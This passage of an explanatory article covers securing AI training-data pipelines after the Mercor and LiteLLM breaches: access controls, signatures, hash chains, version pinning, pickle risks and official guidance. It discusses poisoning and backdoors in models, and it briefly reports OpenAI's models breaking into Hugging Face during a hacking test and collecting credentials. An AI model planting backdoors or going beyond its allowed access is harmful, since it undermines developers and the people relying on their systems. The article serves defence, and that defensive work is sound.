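Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, whose claims it disputes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, unless Mercor no longer counts Meta as a frontier lab.

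The breach does not seem to have damaged Mercor's business for long. In July the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. Investors may have judged that losing Meta mattered less than demand from other customers. If so, other suppliers have only a modest commercial reason to spend more on security.

### Who can change the data

Least access means giving each person and program only the permissions their task requires. A scanner needs to read code but not to publish releases, so this control would have stopped the attack at LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff say they are moving tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments. They also plan to replace the stored passwords with short-lived credentials, which would be of little use a day later if stolen.

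The number of people with access matters as well. If 200 employees can each edit a training set, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With ten such employees, it is about 1%. The access list identifies who could change the data, but not who did or whether the people on it were honest.

Separation of duties solves part of that problem by requiring a second person to approve each change. If an attacker has to compromise two of the ten accounts in the same year, and the compromises are independent, the chance drops to about 0.0045% (45 possible pairs × 0.001²). Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because malware in a shared environment, like the one at LiteLLM, can steal everyone's passwords at once.

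Approval shows that two people agreed to a change, but not that the second one understood it. Someone approving an update of 10,000 examples will probably look at a summary and a small sample. If 250 of the examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads 20 at random, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that the sample contains a poisoned one. The reviewer would then still have to recognise it. Two-person approval works best against changes that should not happen at all, such as an edit to a dataset the team had already declared final.

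### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer's program computes the file's hash and combines it with the key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signer held the secret key and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't show that the data is clean, because a supplier can sign a poisoned dataset, knowingly or not.

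A stolen key also produces valid signatures. The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM packages used real publishing credentials, so PyPI had no obvious reason to reject the upload. LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and its libraries. Users who check the signatures are protected from an attacker who steals only the publishing password, but not from one who finds the signing key in the same place.

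Users also need the right public key. LiteLLM recommends fetching it from an address that contains the hash of a particular code version, because the content at that address can't change. Fetching it by release name is easier, but then the user relies on the rules that stop people from changing what that name refers to.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers sign the original version of their training data and that whoever changes it later sign the revised version. The recommendation covers fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as pretraining text. In the case of the 48,000 filtered examples, an employee without a signing key could not pass off the altered file as the approved one. An employee with a key could, but the signature would identify them, which would make an investigation much shorter and might deter some people from trying.

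### Keeping a history that nobody can rewrite

A signed file doesn't show what happened to earlier versions. For that, the agencies recommend an append-only record, to which people can add entries but in which they can't alter old ones. The usual way to build one is a hash chain, where each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes entry 40 in a record of 1,000 entries, its hash changes, which changes every later hash, up to h₁₀₀₀. Anyone who kept the original h₁₀₀₀ can detect the change by recomputing the chain.

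An administrator who controls the whole record could alter entry 40 and then recompute all the later hashes, leaving a chain that looks consistent. The organization therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as another department or an outside auditor. The hash is only a few dozen characters long, so sending it takes almost no effort.

Checking that a document belongs to a set of a billion can also be fast. A program can hash the documents in pairs, hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. The check then takes about 30 hashes from this tree, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

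NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers store a picture as a new entry, with a note of the change, even when they have only resized or cropped it permanently. This could multiply the storage required for a large image collection. The agencies also acknowledge that developers sometimes have to delete old material, which a strictly append-only database does not allow. A developer can reduce both problems by keeping only hashes and descriptions in the permanent record and storing the data itself elsewhere. After a deletion, the record still shows that the item existed and when it was deleted.

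An intact history proves that nobody has rewritten the entries since the last hash was sent outside the organization, but it can't show that an entry was accurate when it was made. If the employee adds the 250 examples through the normal procedure and describes them as "extra customer-service dialogues", the record will keep that description even if it is misleading.

### Knowing which software is in the pipeline

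When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, every company that used Python for AI work had to find out whether it had installed one of the two compromised versions. LiteLLM published programs that search build logs for the version numbers. A company with an up-to-date list of its software components could have looked up the answer, as long as the list included indirect components. Many projects had installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it.

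A component list shows which components a company has recorded in its product. It does not show whether those components are sound, so version 1.82.8 would have looked like a routine update on the list until someone reported a problem.

Pinning is more useful for prevention. The developer specifies the exact version of each component, ideally with its hash, so the build system does not install a new version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the attack because LiteLLM's developers had pinned the components inside it. They had not pinned Trivy, and they identified this as one of three causes of the attack.

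Pinned versions eventually need replacing, and Dholakia and Jaff now want a waiting period before each upgrade. Like the proposed delay for Wikipedia snapshots, this gives other people time to find problems. One day would have been more than enough against the LiteLLM attack, but even a week would have been too short for the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month. Waiting also delays security fixes, so developers have to make exceptions for urgent ones, and attackers can try to make a malicious release look urgent.

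A developer can also compare a published package with the source code that supposedly produced it. After the attack, LiteLLM's team did this for its last 20 releases on PyPI and found all of them matched. The same comparison would have exposed both malicious versions. This check is much easier for a package of readable code than for a trained model, because training a model twice can give different weights even when no one has tampered with it.

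### Tracing data after a supplier's breach

Provenance records matter most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer holds 100,000 examples from a supplier and learns in June that an intruder was in the supplier's systems from 24 to 30 March. The intruder can't have changed examples that the developer received and hashed before 24 March, and the developer can confirm this by recomputing the hashes. If the records show that 3,000 of the other examples were on the supplier's systems that week, one person could check those in 50 hours at a minute each. Without records, the developer would have to check all 100,000, which would take almost 1,700 hours.

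Hashes that a developer computes at delivery are more reliable for detecting tampering than the supplier's own records, which the intruder may also have had access to. But these hashes can't reveal changes made before delivery, because an example that was already altered when it was hashed will still match.

For pictures and other media, NSA, CISA and FBI also mention content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits that stay with the file. The agencies caution that these give context but can't show whether the content is true. Credentials would help more with a photograph attributed to a news agency than with a comment about a car, since the commenter may be a real customer or someone paid to write it.

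The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that their systems contain no "known" compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate. Elsewhere, the agencies ask suppliers to explain how they filter data and to provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. Test results are more informative than the certificate, at least about known attacks.

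An audit can establish that a supplier followed certain security practices at the time of the audit. LiteLLM's developers were scanning their code with a respected tool, which an auditor would normally count in their favour. Audits may therefore be more reliable at catching neglect than at catching a chain of compromises like the one that reached Mercor.

Having contractors work on the developer's own platform is more dependable, because the supplier then stores few or none of the finished examples. Mercor credits this with limiting the harm to its customers. An intruder at the supplier could still misuse contractors' accounts, but would have to submit poisoned examples one at a time and get them past any checks the developer runs. None of this helps if the supplier itself is dishonest. In that case, it is more useful to test whether a dataset leans one way on average.

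### Files that attack the computer

Developers also download finished models, often as the starting point for fine-tuning. Some model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and these run when a program loads the file. An attacker can therefore upload a malicious model to a sharing site and take over a computer that loads it, even if nobody uses the model. The attacker can then steal passwords or alter training data stored on the same network.

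Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of their layout, so opening such a file runs no code unless an attacker exploits a bug in the program that reads it. The weights can still contain a backdoor. Scanning a pickle file for dangerous instructions does not detect a backdoor in the weights either, and it protects less well against malicious code because an attacker may be able to disguise the instructions.

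Datasets can carry attacks of this kind too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. A dataset uploaded to the site served as an exploit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The models then collected credentials and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. The attack did not depend on anyone training on the dataset.

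Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to The Record, the company's staff had more than 17,000 logged events from the attack to analyse. Hugging Face at least addressed whether anything had been altered, which Mercor did not. How reassuring its answer is depends on how the company checked. Comparing every public file with hashes kept on a separate system would come close to proving that the files were unaltered, while searching the logs would reveal only tampering that had been logged.

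### Where gaps remain

The table lists the main controls at each stage of the pipeline. The last column covers the case where the developer has applied those controls properly.

| Stage | Possible attack | Controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection | Someone plants or replaces pages | Hashes, holding periods, block lists | Text that was false from the start |
| Data supplier | An intruder or worker alters examples | Work on the developer's platform, audits, hashes at delivery | Changes before delivery |
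| Filtered data in storage | An employee adds examples | Least access, second approval, signatures, append-only records | Approved changes that look harmless |
| Software | A library alters data or steals passwords | Pinned versions, isolation, waiting periods, component lists | Malware that nobody finds during the wait |
| Downloaded model | The file runs code, or the weights hold a backdoor | Safe file formats, signed weights | A backdoor in correctly signed weights |
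| Checkpoints and release | Someone replaces the model | Signed checkpoints, separate approval for release | Poison the model has already learned |

Most of these gaps concern content that was already bad when an authorised person or a normal process accepted it. The software row is different because a malicious library can undermine the controls in the other rows. If it steals the signing key or changes the program that checks signatures, data that an attacker has altered may still pass the checks. This is a good reason to run the checks on a separate machine with as little software as possible.

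### Official guidance

US authorities released the agencies' voluntary data security guidance in May 2025. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These are mainly organisations that use AI systems, and many will fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained.

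Its advice on storage, access and signatures is specific, but its advice on content is much vaguer. The agencies say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, which they call "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't properly vet web-crawled datasets not to use them until there is infrastructure for establishing trust. A hospital fine-tuning a small model on its own records could follow this advice, but the developer of a large language model would have to give up most of its training text to do so. The hospital's model would probably also start from a large language model trained on such text.

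Two of the agencies' other recommendations now look weak. If there is only a little poison, they suggest adding clean data to outnumber it. Five months later, the 250-document experiment showed that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The agencies also suggest that a slow change in a system's performance probably reflects a natural change in its inputs, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. That may be a fair rule for crude sabotage, but a backdoor causes neither kind of change until somebody uses the trigger, and a campaign of planted articles could shift a model's answers gradually over several versions.

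The agencies recognise that data from users requires the same care as other training data. They want developers to retest and revalidate a system whenever it takes in new data or feedback. For a company that trains on votes from millions of people, this would mean treating the feedback button as a point where data enters the pipeline.

### The law in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that poison the training data or pretrained components. Pretrained components matter because a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can inherit a backdoor from it.

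The Article does not name specific controls or set a detection rate, and "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. A fixed rate would be hard to justify because filters do poorly against an attacker who has prepared for them. A regulator could more easily ask for evidence of storage and access controls, because it can check whether a company has signed records of its data.

These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

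### How widely developers use these controls

Outsiders often learn which controls were missing only after a breach. LiteLLM was already one of the most widely used libraries in AI when its developers began to isolate their build steps, pin their tools and sign their Docker images. Mercor says the steps it has taken since March include audits of all its outside software, regular changes of passwords and keys, tighter network controls and round-the-clock monitoring, but it doesn't say how much of this it was already doing.

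All of Mercor's listed measures would make another break-in less likely or easier to notice, but none is specific to training data, as signing each batch of examples or giving customers hashes to compare would be. Public datasets have a similar gap, since the hashes described earlier are little used. Companies have strong reasons to prevent theft, because customers and courts can see stolen files on a leak site. An altered example produces no such evidence, and a supplier that never checks for alterations will have none to report.
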